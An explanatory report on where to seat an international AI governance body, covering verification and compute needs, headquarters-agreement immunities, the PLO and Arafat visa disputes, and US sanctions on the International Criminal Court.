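# Choosing a host location for an international AI governance institution: security, infrastructure and legal reach

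## What an AI institution needs from its host

An international organization has no territory of its own. Its staff, meeting rooms, archives and machines are in some country, and they depend on that country's police, courts, visa officers and power grid. The host state is the country where an international institution has its headquarters or facilities. The seat is the place that the institution's founding treaty or statute names as its headquarters. A headquarters agreement is the treaty between the institution and its host state that sets the institution's legal position there. Governments now have to decide where to host AI institutions. In July 2026, 29 states signed a treaty for an AI organization in Shanghai, and South Korea has been choosing a city for a hub of UN agencies.

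How much the host matters depends on the institution's work. An annual conference needs little from its host country and can move to another the next year, but a data center that draws gigawatts of power cannot move that quickly.

Proposals for international AI institutions cover that whole span. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves badly. An AI Safety Project, modeled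 on the physics laboratory CERN, would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. The paper leaves open whether states should create new organizations for these tasks or adapt existing ones.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) centers its proposals on compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. National regulators would supervise the largest training runs. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonize the national rules and check that states follow them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would carry out frontier training.

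The best location for an institution depends on whether it convenes governments and scientists, verifies compliance, or develops AI jointly. One organization may do several of these, but a country that suits one function can be wrong for another.

### Convening governments and scientists

A secretariat is the permanent staff that runs an institution's meetings, reports and daily work. It needs offices, conference halls, good flight connections and a host that grants visas to every delegation. Visa access is the hardest of these to replace. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's annual meeting on the subject, drew more than 3,000 participants to Geneva in July 2026, with 163 countries represented, according to *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. A host that kept out even a few of those delegations would change which countries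 are represented. Cost also affects attendance. Most states already keep diplomats in Geneva and New York, but a poor country with no embassy in a new host city would have to pay for every trip.

A scientific panel needs even less from its host. The UN's panel writes one summary report a year from existing research, so it does not need laboratories or large computers, and its members can do much of their work at home. Many cities could host such a panel, provided it can keep its distance from governments. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers who act on their states' interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* adds that governments will use an assessment only if it is also attuned to political realities, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance independence with political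 awareness. A panel whose offices, staff and budget all came from one interested government would struggle with both.

### Verifying compliance

A verification body checks whether states or companies keep agreed rules, and the more closely it checks, the more it needs. In the least intrusive option Ho and colleagues describe, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization go further and monitor whether countries adopt the agreed regulations. The most intrusive option is to detect and inspect large data centers, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. An ordinary office is enough for collecting self-reports, but inspection requires people who can enter many countries, often ones that distrust each other, and a secure place to analyze what they bring back.

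Belfield's agency would move along this range in stages. It would first compare companies' published safety policies with what they promised and what independent testers find. It could then monitor chips remotely. In one scheme, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it computes. The agency would visit data centers last, to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips. Remote checks would save some travel, but every party would still have to trust that nobody alters the results at the place that receives them.

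Safety testers need controlled access to a model and may need its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a laboratory that held them for American and Chinese developers would be an extraordinary target for theft. Ho and colleagues noted that states may fear losing secrets to adversaries through inspections, and thought that information security could only partly address this fear. Developers would also have to trust the host's own intelligence service to stay out of the laboratory. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the agency's verdict would also determine who may buy advanced chips, which gives every state a reason to pressure the inspectors. For safety testing, the confidence of rival states therefore probably matters more than cheap electricity.

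Belfield argues that inspectors could monitor AI training because it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of power in places that outsiders can find. This is a reply to critics of the nuclear comparison, who object that AI is intangible software with nothing for an inspector to visit. Belfield concedes their point for the finished model. The argument also depends on progress still requiring huge concentrations of chips. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. An inspectorate would then have far more places to watch.

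### Developing AI jointly

A joint development project, in which several states build advanced AI together, makes the heaviest demands on a site. Proposals for such projects include "CERN for AI" and "Intelsat for AGI". Belfield forecast in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The data center would hold tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and draw 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people, after cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Few countries could supply that. Ho and colleagues pointed out that the cloud industry and its chip supply chain are concentrated in a small number of countries, so a host with ample electricity may still need another government's permission to obtain the chips.

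An AI institution also needs protection for its model weights. RAND, a US research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal staff. Belfield expected companies to need help from their own country's intelligence and security agencies to hold off a hostile state. This is awkward in a multinational project, because the agency best placed to protect the weights belongs to the host, and the other members may want the weights protected from that agency too.

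Some joint projects don't need a giant data center. The Frontier AI Collaborative could contract for access to models that companies have already built. The AI Safety Project would need substantial compute and agreements with developers, but its exposure to security risks would depend on the research. Ho and colleagues observed that researchers can design and run many safety tests through a remote interface, without holding the model's weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, but they may not need to study the newest and most sensitive models. A safety project that accepted these limits could choose among more countries than a project that trained frontier models.

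### The institutions of December 2026

The UN has two standing bodies for AI, and neither has a single seat. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up both in August 2025 and confined them to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of any nationality. It released a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It first met in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, and will meet in New York on May 3–4, 2027.

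The resolution provided no new money for a headquarters. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange a secretariat within existing resources, so the staff work from several cities. UN ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat with people from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva and UNESCO in Paris, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. UN ODET lists its own locations as New York, Geneva and Valencia in *Who we are*. In the transcript *Setting the Scene*, the hosts of the Dialogue's opening in Geneva introduce the heads of ITU and UNESCO and the UN's technology envoy as the leaders of its joint secretariat. The Panel held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026. This arrangement spares the UN a contest over where to put a headquarters, but it leaves the work short of money, and a state can gain influence by paying for staff as well as by hosting them.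 Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* describes UN ODET as heavily reliant on voluntary funding, with only a handful of secured posts, and urges clear vetting of outside money.

Other bodies are smaller or looser:

- The OECD, in Paris, maintains a set of AI principles and an observatory of national AI policies.
- The UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab, in Valencia, helps those who put AI governance into practice to share what they learn.
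- Ten states and the EU agreed in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. These are government bodies that test models, and each works in its own country.
- The International AI Safety Report has no seat either. Its advisers come from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, according to the UK government's page on the *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, which describes the state of the project in 2025.
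- The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have moved from country to country. When Belfield wrote, each host government supplied the secretariat, and Belfield proposed a permanent one for continuity.

None of these bodies inspects data centers on behalf of the world's governments, and none trains frontier models for them.

### Guterres's call for a framework

On November 23, 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, and to establish independent, credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he said countries needed independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls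 for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested states could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Summit participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for the Global South, and these pools would need their own sites.

A day later Guterres told the Security Council that states should use the Panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, including common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither body can verify risks itself under its present mandate. The Panel will not set rules or enforce standards, and the Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement role. Independent oversight would therefore require either a much wider mandate for the existing bodies or a new institution, which would need a seat.

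The timetable looks hard to keep. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December. A decision would most naturally come at the UN's review of its Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the two bodies continue. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) places the review in September 2027. It also quotes the first Dialogue's co-chairs, who found that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance."

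### One institution, several sites

A new institution does not have to put everything in one country. The IAEA has its headquarters in Vienna but keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. An AI body could hold its assemblies in a diplomatic city, test models in a guarded laboratory in a second country, and rent or build data centers in a third. Inspectors would have to travel to wherever the chips are anyway. But each extra site adds another government and set of laws to deal with, and each link that carries model weights between sites is another place where they could be stolen.

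States choosing a location have to ask who could use the courts, the border police or the electricity supply to interfere with the institution once it has moved in. They also have to ask which AI companies it could regulate from there, which may depend more on its members' laws than on its address. The risk of spying or attack matters most if the institution holds model weights or inspection records, and the computing it can run depends on chips and power that the host may not control. Someone also has to choose the location. The General Assembly settled the Dialogue's two cities in one paragraph of a resolution, because a two-day meeting leaves little under the host's control. States would have far more reason to dispute the location of a laboratory or a data center.

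## The headquarters agreement and what it protects

In a headquarters agreement, a host government promises not to use some of its powers over an institution on its territory. Inviolability bars host authorities from entering, searching or seizing the institution's premises or archives without its consent. Immunity protects the institution or its staff from lawsuits and enforcement in national courts.

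The United Nations (1947) concluded the best-known of these agreements with the United States, for its seat in New York. A year earlier, the United Nations (1946) had adopted the General Convention, a companion treaty on privileges and immunities. The General Convention applies in every state that has joined it, while the headquarters agreement applies only in the US. If the two conflict outright, the headquarters agreement prevails. An AI body within the UN would share these protections, but one outside it would have to negotiate its own, probably starting from the same clauses.

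### The 1947 agreement, clause by clause

Federal, state and local officers may not enter the headquarters district on duty without the Secretary-General's consent, and nobody may deliver a court summons or seize private property there without it. In return, the United Nations must keep the district from becoming a refuge for people who are avoiding arrest. An annex limited the district to a small area between First Avenue and the riverside highway, from 42nd to 48th Street. Other land can be added only through a supplemental agreement with the American authorities, although the General Convention separately makes all UN premises inviolable.

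The district is still American territory. Federal, state and local law applies there except where the two treaties provide otherwise, and American courts can hear cases about what happens inside. A theft in the building is a crime under New York law, but the police need an invitation to investigate it there.

The UN can also override local law in the headquarters district. Section 8 lets it make any regulations there that its work requires, and American laws don't apply in the district to the extent that they conflict with those regulations. If the US thinks a regulation exceeds this power, the dispute goes to arbitration, and the regulation stays in force in the meantime. Reasonable local fire rules apply whatever the UN decides. Section 8 may be the most valuable clause in the agreement for an AI institution, since a similar clause would let it write its own data security rules without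 waiting for the host's parliament.

The UN headquarters agreement bars American authorities from impeding travel by delegates, UN officials, experts on mission, accredited journalists or anyone else the UN invites on official business, regardless of US relations with the traveler's government. The US must issue visas promptly and without charge, though it has refused some. It may not expel people for what they do in their official capacity, but it otherwise keeps control over entry and residence.

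The General Convention contains the main rules on communications. A member must treat the United Nations' official messages at least as well as those of any other government. It may not censor them, and it must let the organization use codes and sealed bags. The drafters had cables and radiograms in mind, and these clauses do not mention interception. The 1947 agreement let the UN run radio facilities outside the headquarters district where efficiency required it, and American authorities had to help it, on agreed terms, to obtain premises and bring them into the district. This is a useful precedent for technical sites, since a host could treat a distant data center the same way.

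The UN pays no direct taxes, though it does pay for utilities. It is also exempt from customs duties, bans and restrictions on goods it imports or exports for official use. A host with the same obligation could not stop an AI institution from importing chips, but the clause does not clearly help a foreign seller who needs an export license to ship them.

The American authorities must use their powers to ensure that the United Nations receives electricity, water and other services on equitable terms. During an interruption, they must treat its needs as equal in importance to those of essential US government agencies. That promise is easy to keep for an office building, but a host might hesitate to make it for a data center that draws gigawatts.

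Only the UN can decide to move its headquarters. But it cannot sell its land without American consent, and if it leaves, the US has the right to buy the property at a fair price. An AI institution would want separate terms for its chips and data.

Disputes about the agreement that negotiation does not settle go to three arbitrators under Section 21. The Secretary-General names one and the US Secretary of State names another. These two choose the third, and if they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses.

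### The dispute over the PLO mission, 1987–88

Congress tested that clause. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), a UN observer since 1974, ran its mission from a building on East 65th Street, outside the headquarters district. The district's inviolability did not cover the office, so its legal case rested on the clauses about entry and residence.

In May 1987 opponents of the PLO in the Senate introduced a bill to outlaw its offices in the US. Congress passed it that December without committee hearings, as a rider to an act that funded the State Department. The resulting Anti-Terrorism Act made it unlawful to maintain an office on the PLO's behalf or with its money, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary." Congress found in *22 USC 5201* that the PLO was directly responsible for the murder of an American on the cruise liner Achille Lauro in 1985. President Reagan signed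 the Act on December 22, and it was to take effect 90 days later.

The State Department had opposed the bill. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion Concerning the Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate* (1988) quotes a January 1987 letter in which the Secretary of State told a senator that the US had to admit the PLO mission's staff. A year later, after the Act had passed, the American mission to the UN conceded in writing that applying it to the PLO mission would be contrary to the headquarters agreement.

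On January 14, 1988, the Secretary-General invoked Section 21. The US replied that it would not formally enter the procedure and that no dispute existed yet because nobody had enforced the Act. The UN named its arbitrator in February, but the US named none. On March 2 the General Assembly voted 143 to 0, with the US not taking part, to ask the Court whether the US had to arbitrate. Nine days later the US told the UN that the Attorney General would close the mission "irrespective of any obligations" under the agreement, and that arbitration would serve no useful purpose. When the Act took effect, the Justice Department sued in a federal court in New York to shut the mission.

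The International Court of Justice concluded unanimously on April 26 that the US had to arbitrate. The judges held that a dispute can exist before anyone carries out the contested decision. They also held that the arbitration clause was meant to settle such disputes without going to national courts first, and they recalled the principle that international law prevails over domestic law. They left the arbitrators to decide whether closing the mission would breach the agreement. The opinion was advisory, and the US still did not name an arbitrator.

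The case in New York went ahead before Judge Edmund Palmieri, whose ruling of June 29, 1988 is an annex to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*. Palmieri would not order the government to arbitrate, reasoning that how the US honors its treaties is a foreign policy question for the executive. He also would not wait for arbitrators before interpreting an American statute. He sided with the UN on the headquarters agreement, reasoning that the right to enter and reside would be of little use without an office to work in, and that the US had accepted observer missions for forty years.

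Palmieri then turned to the conflict between the treaty and the Act. In American law the two rank equally, and a later statute defeats an earlier treaty if they are irreconcilable and Congress has clearly shown its intent to override the treaty. Palmieri found no such clear intent. The Act mentioned neither the mission nor the headquarters agreement. Its "notwithstanding" clause referred to law but not to treaties, although another part of the same legislation expressly included treaties. No member of Congress had declared an intent to override the agreement, and most who discussed the point had denied any conflict. Palmieri therefore held that the Act did not apply to the mission. On August 29 the government announced that it would not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

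A host legislature can thus override a headquarters agreement in its own courts, at least in the US. Palmieri accepted that Congress had this power, and one more sentence in the Act could have closed the office. Congress had overridden a treaty in the 1880s. The Supreme Court first read a law against Chinese laborers narrowly to save the treaty, but Congress amended the law four years later, and the Court then gave effect to it. The courts' demand for clarity still gives an institution some protection, because legislators have to admit that they are breaking a treaty, and in 1987 none was willing to.

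States drafting a new agreement could fix one fault that the dispute exposed. Section 21 covers disagreement over the third arbitrator but not a party's failure to name its own, so the host could stall arbitration by never appointing one. An outside authority should be able to fill any empty seat after a fixed time. The host's constitution also matters. Dutch courts, for example, must set aside a statute that conflicts with treaty provisions binding on everyone.

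### Swiss and South Korean terms

Switzerland settles many of the terms of a headquarters agreement in advance. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities* (2007), known as the Host State Act, lets the cabinet grant protections and sign an agreement without a new law for each institution.

An institution's legal form determines how much protection it gets. The implementing ordinance, which the United Nations (2008) reprinted, gives intergovernmental organizations the full set of protections, including inviolable premises and immunity from legal proceedings. A "quasi-governmental" organization, most of whose members are states or public bodies, can receive inviolable archives, tax exemptions and free movement of funds, but not inviolable premises or immunity for the organization itself. Nongovernmental organizations get no immunities. An AI testing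 body that admitted companies as members might therefore have much weaker protection than one that admitted only states.

The Swiss Federal Assembly also attached conditions that the 1947 agreement lacks. The government approves a purchase of land only if the institution obtains building permits and safety clearance. The government must also make sure the institution has a satisfactory way to settle contract and staff disputes. If the government finds abuse, it may revoke the privileges or rescind the agreement, whereas the 1947 agreement gives the US no right to cancel.

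The Green Climate Fund finances climate projects in developing countries from Songdo, in South Korea. Its headquarters agreement came into force in August 2013, according to the fund's *Headquarters*, and covers much the same subjects as the UN's. *Privileges and Immunities of GCF Staff*, by the Songdo lawyer Kim, reprints the staff article, which gives all staff immunity for their official acts, even after they leave. Only senior staff who are neither Korean nationals nor permanent residents get full diplomatic status. Experts on mission are immune from arrest unless they are Korean. Anyone can sue over damage caused by a staff member's car.

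The nationality rule would weaken a verification body because the host could arrest, or threaten to arrest, an inspector who was its own citizen, while foreign colleagues were safe. The General Convention has no such rule for experts on mission.

A headquarters agreement also applies only in the host state, so it doesn't protect inspectors when they travel abroad. The Green Climate Fund has sought separate agreements with the countries where it works, and the negotiations have not been simple. The Fund's *Template for the Bilateral Agreement on Privileges and Immunities* (2016) notes that several board members thought it was asking for more than the UN conventions give. *Global climate fund seeks legal immunity, tax waiver*, in The Financial Express, describes a draft agreement with Bangladesh that allowed lawsuits over the Fund's borrowing. An AI inspectorate's immunities would be better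 written into its founding treaty, so that every member accepts them on joining.

### Where immunity ends

An institution with immunity still has legal obligations, such as paying its rent and meeting its duty of care, but a national court cannot hear a claim that it has breached them. Under the General Convention, the United Nations is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity in a particular case. Even then, a court may not seize its assets to enforce the judgment.

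Most officials have narrower protection, which covers only what they say and do in their official capacity. It exists for the organization's benefit, and the Secretary-General must waive it when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The convention also requires the UN to provide other ways to settle contract disputes and private claims, and this duty has become the main focus of challenges to immunity in Europe.

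The leading case is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1999. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers whom outside firms had supplied to the European Space Agency's operations center in Darmstadt. When the work ended, they sued the agency, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The German courts declined to hear the case because the agency was immune. The European court found no violation of the right to a court, but it said a material factor was whether the two men had reasonable alternative means to protect their rights. They had such means, because they could go to the agency's appeals board or claim against the firms that had supplied them.

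An institution that offers its staff and contractors no such route risks having a European court refuse to respect its immunity. The test is not absolute, and in 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of victims of the Srebrenica massacre, although they had no other forum in which to sue it. A new AI body could not count on the same deference, because that case concerned military operations under the UN Security Council's authority. It would be safer with an independent staff tribunal and an arbitration clause in every contract.

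In the US, the source of an institution's immunity can determine whether it can be sued. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank arm that lends to private companies, helped finance a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers and fishers sued it in Washington, D.C., over pollution from the plant. The IFC claimed immunity under a 1945 statute that gives international organizations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but American law has since allowed suits over their commercial activities. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that the statute gives international organizations whatever immunity foreign governments currently have, so the IFC was open to such suits too.

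Lower courts still dismissed the villagers' case later, because it was based on conduct in India rather than in the US. The Supreme Court had also noted that an organization's charter can grant more immunity than the statute does, and gave the UN's convention as an example. An American judge could consider an AI institution's work commercial if it tested models for a fee, so the institution would want full immunity in a treaty that the US had joined.

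### An example: servers that hold model weights

Suppose a verification body owns a building in its host state and keeps servers there that hold confidential model weights, which two AI companies have lent it for testing. The body has obtained the same terms that the UN has under its two treaties.

The host's police, intelligence service and regulators may not search the servers without the consent of the body's head, even with a warrant. The General Convention bans searches by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action. The companies' ownership of the weights does not remove this protection, because the archives clause covers documents that the United Nations holds as well as those it owns. It is less certain that a file of numbers counts as a "document", since the drafters in 1946 were thinking of paper. If the body suspected an employee of copying weights, it could let the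 police in on conditions that kept them away from everything else.

None of this protects the companies, so a court with jurisdiction over one of them could order it to produce its own copy of the weights.

If a company's model weights leaked, the company could not sue the institution in the host's courts unless the institution waived its immunity, and the company would need a second waiver to collect any money. A company would therefore probably insist on arbitration, and on insurance or a guarantee fund, before handing over its weights. The host could prosecute an employee who sold the weights, because selling them is not an official act and so carries no immunity. An employee who leaked them through carelessness at work would probably be immune. An outside maintenance firm would have no immunity unless the agreement granted it, which could make the firm the easiest target for a lawsuit.

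Local data protection law would apply in the building until the institution replaced it with its own regulation, though the host's regulator could not enter to check compliance. Companies that supplied data would still be bound by the laws that already applied to them. EU rules on sending personal data abroad, for example, cover transfers to international organizations.

Safety and planning law would apply as well. The body's own regulations could not override reasonable fire rules, though inspectors would need permission to enter. In Switzerland the body would need building permits and safety clearance before it could buy the site. An annex to the United Nations' 1947 headquarters agreement requires the Secretary-General to give passes to city and state workers who inspect and repair pipes and conduits within the headquarters district. A spy could use such a pass to enter a building where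 model weights are stored, so the AI body's agreement should allow it to vet and escort these workers.

### Servers that a cloud company runs

The body has weaker legal protection if it rents computing from a private cloud company. The General Convention protects the United Nations' property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", so files that the body owns should remain immune on the company's servers. But the company owns the servers and the building, and it has no immunity. Police with a warrant could enter, and a court could order the company's staff to hand over data.

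The archives clause may not protect the borrowed weights. It covers documents "belonging to" the organization or "held by it", but the weights belong to the AI companies, and the cloud company physically holds them. The body could argue that it holds the weights through its contractor, but a judge might disagree, and the host would already have a copy by the time of the ruling. Encrypting the weights with keys that only the body controls would help protect them in storage. But chips must normally decrypt the weights to run a model, so the machines need protection too.

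A new agreement would have to add several terms:

- a definition of archives that includes model weights, test results, logs and encryption keys, whoever owns or stores them;
- inviolability for the rented server rooms, on the precedent of the UN's off-site radio facilities;
- a duty on host authorities to send every demand for data to the body, and a ban on secret orders to the cloud company;
- a division of liability for leaks among the body, the cloud company and the AI companies, with arbitration for claims against the body;
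- agreed safety and planning inspections, by people whom both the host and the body have cleared;
- a right to remove or erase the data if the body leaves, the contract ends or the cloud company goes bankrupt.

The cloud company is not a party to the treaty, so its contract has to match these terms. The host could also pass a law binding the company to them. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg shows that a host will sign a treaty to protect another party's servers inside a data center. But if the cloud company is headquartered in a third country, the host's promises do not bind that country's courts. The body would then need either to have that government sign as well or to use a different supplier.

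## How states put pressure on institutions despite the agreement

A host government still controls its border, whatever it promised in the headquarters agreement, and the agreement does not bind other governments. Large contributors can withhold money. A supplier state is a country whose law binds the companies that provide an institution's chips, cloud services or banking. It can order those companies to stop serving the institution, and it can impose sanctions on the institution's staff.

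An institution may have less legal protection against pressure from a supplier state than from its host. A host that turns away an invited guest may be breaking a treaty, and the institution can demand arbitration, but a supplier state may never have promised the institution anything. The institution can also choose its host, whereas most of the leading AI chips, cloud services and models come from American companies wherever it settles.

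### Refusing entry

In November 1988 Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the PLO, applied for a visa to address the General Assembly in New York. The US Secretary of State, George Shultz, refused it on November 26, five months after Judge Palmieri had prevented the closure of the PLO's mission in the city.

The American argument relied on a condition Congress attached when it approved the headquarters agreement in 1947. Under it, nothing in the agreement could weaken the country's right "to safeguard its own security and completely to control the entrance of aliens" into any American territory other than the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the routes to it. The State Department treated the security wording as a separate right that applied even to a trip to the headquarters. It said Arafat knew of and condoned terrorism by PLO members, and was therefore an accessory to it.

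The UN's Legal Counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, answered two days later in the *Statement by the Legal Counsel* (1988). He held that the US had to admit people whom the UN invited and was violating the agreement, which contains no security exception for such visits. The wording of Congress's condition also supports the UN if the exception for the headquarters district covers the whole sentence. The US could then confine Arafat to the district, a few blocks of Manhattan, but not keep him out of it.

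The General Assembly agreed with Fleischhauer, voting 151 to 2 for a resolution that called the US refusal to give Arafat a visa a violation of the host's legal obligations. The State Department described its decision as "firm and final" but said it would not block moving the debate, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Arabs Push for U.N. Move to Geneva* (1988). The Assembly then moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on December 13.

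On August 29, 2025, the State Department announced that the US would again refuse Palestinian officials, denying and revoking their visas before the Assembly's September session. The decision affected President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 others, but the staff of the Palestinian mission in New York received waivers under the headquarters agreement. The department said national security justified holding the Palestinian leadership to account for broken commitments. It objected, among other things, to the Palestinians' appeals to international courts and their campaign for recognition as a state. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, replied that all members and observers should be able to attend, and that the UN would raise the matter with the department under the agreement. The Assembly stayed in New York this time and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, which he did on September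 25.

The US gave broader reasons for refusing entry in 2025 than in 1988, when it alleged complicity in terrorism. A state hosting an AI body could stretch security grounds further, because governments treat frontier AI itself as a security matter. It would be easy to refuse an engineer from a rival state. Video is a fair substitute for attending a speech or a committee meeting, but an engineer must be present to examine a server in a locked room.

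Inspectors also need visas for the countries they inspect, so any state with large data centers can obstruct them, even if it doesn't host the institution. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member has 30 days to object to a name on the list of inspectors, and must give those it accepts multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. A similar rule in an AI treaty would prevent visa disputes just before each inspection, though a state could still object to the inspectors it feared most.

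### Withholding money

Since 2025 the UN and other international organizations have cut more than 3,000 jobs in Geneva or begun moving them to cheaper places, according to a Reuters survey of a dozen agencies and local authorities, reported in TimesLIVE's *UN presence in Geneva shrinks amid waning funding and US support*. The total includes about a fifth of the UN's posts in the city. The International Organization for Migration went from about 1,000 staff in Geneva to 600, and UNICEF is moving about 70% of its 400 Geneva staff elsewhere.

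Switzerland has offered money to limit these losses, which it did not cause. The US provided $3.93 billion of the $18.7 billion that the 21 largest Geneva-based organizations received in 2023, about three times as much as Germany, the next-largest state contributor. Beatty, Conde and Bokung give these figures in *Geopolitical Transformations and the Near Future of International Geneva* (2026) and put unpaid US dues to the UN at $4 billion as of June 2026. The Reuters article's figure of more than $2 billion covers only the core budget.

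The job losses are weak evidence of deliberate pressure on any one institution, because the Trump administration cut foreign aid in general and other donors made cuts too. Swissinfo's *Ripple effect of aid freeze becomes real in Geneva* reports that the UK reduced its aid budget by 40% and that Switzerland cut its contributions by 5.6%. But the losses show how much a large contributor could damage an institution if it wanted to.

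Members have a legal duty to pay dues assessed by formula, but Beatty and colleagues note that states withhold or delay them to exert political pressure. Under the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. Voluntary contributions are even easier to stop, and donors can earmark them for the work they favor.

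The UN's AI office relies heavily on voluntary contributions. A secretariat that loses a fifth of its budget can publish less and leave posts vacant, but a testing laboratory with a fixed cloud bill might have to stop testing. Some members may prefer to contribute computing time instead of cash. If American cloud companies supplied that time, the US government could interrupt it by ending the contribution or by restricting the companies.

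### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and other grave crimes. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. President Trump responded on February 6, 2025 with an executive order, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (White House, 2025). The US argues that the court has no jurisdiction over Americans or Israelis, since neither country is a member. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality.

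The order lets the US government put foreign people and organizations on a sanctions list. It freezes any of their property that is in the US or held by Americans, and bars Americans and American companies from giving them money, goods or services. People on the list and their close relatives may not enter the US. The government may also list anyone who gives them material support, including foreign companies. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers these rules.

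The first person on the list was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. heise online's *Criminal Court* describes this as Microsoft blocking the account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to ..." according to JusticeInfo. Microsoft had also said that it was in contact with the court during the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official. Service to the court could have continued even though Khan lost his account, so part of the dispute is about who disconnected him.

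The court decided that it could not depend on such distinctions. In October 2025 it announced that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a German state-owned company. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, a court official, said the court had to reduce its dependence "even if this is expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term" (Brussels Signal, 2025). By late September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

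European suppliers were vulnerable too. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that same month that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. The US had not yet sanctioned the court itself. ProcoliX was in the host state and under Dutch law, but a company on the sanctions list can lose access to American software and many banking services, and a small firm may not want to take that risk for one client.

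On October 9, 2026, the US added the whole International Criminal Court to its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate," according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The same day, the Treasury issued four general licenses permitting some dealings that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit. One allows the transactions necessary to keep the court running for 180 days, until early April 2027, which the State Department said would give the court's members time to make progress on American concerns.

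Another license, which has no end date, lets American IT companies continue to supply and maintain the court's telecommunications and business software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays a Dutch newspaper's report. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that the US often grants exemptions that serve its economic and security interests. The Treasury can revoke such a license whenever it chooses, so the court's remaining access to American technology depends on a government that wants to cripple it.

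None of this required the Netherlands to break its headquarters agreement. Dutch police did not enter the court, and Dutch judges did not lift its immunity. Interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) before the October decision, the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggested that Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot". Thorne was speculating about motives, but the method would work on any institution that uses American suppliers.

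### Sanctions on individual staff

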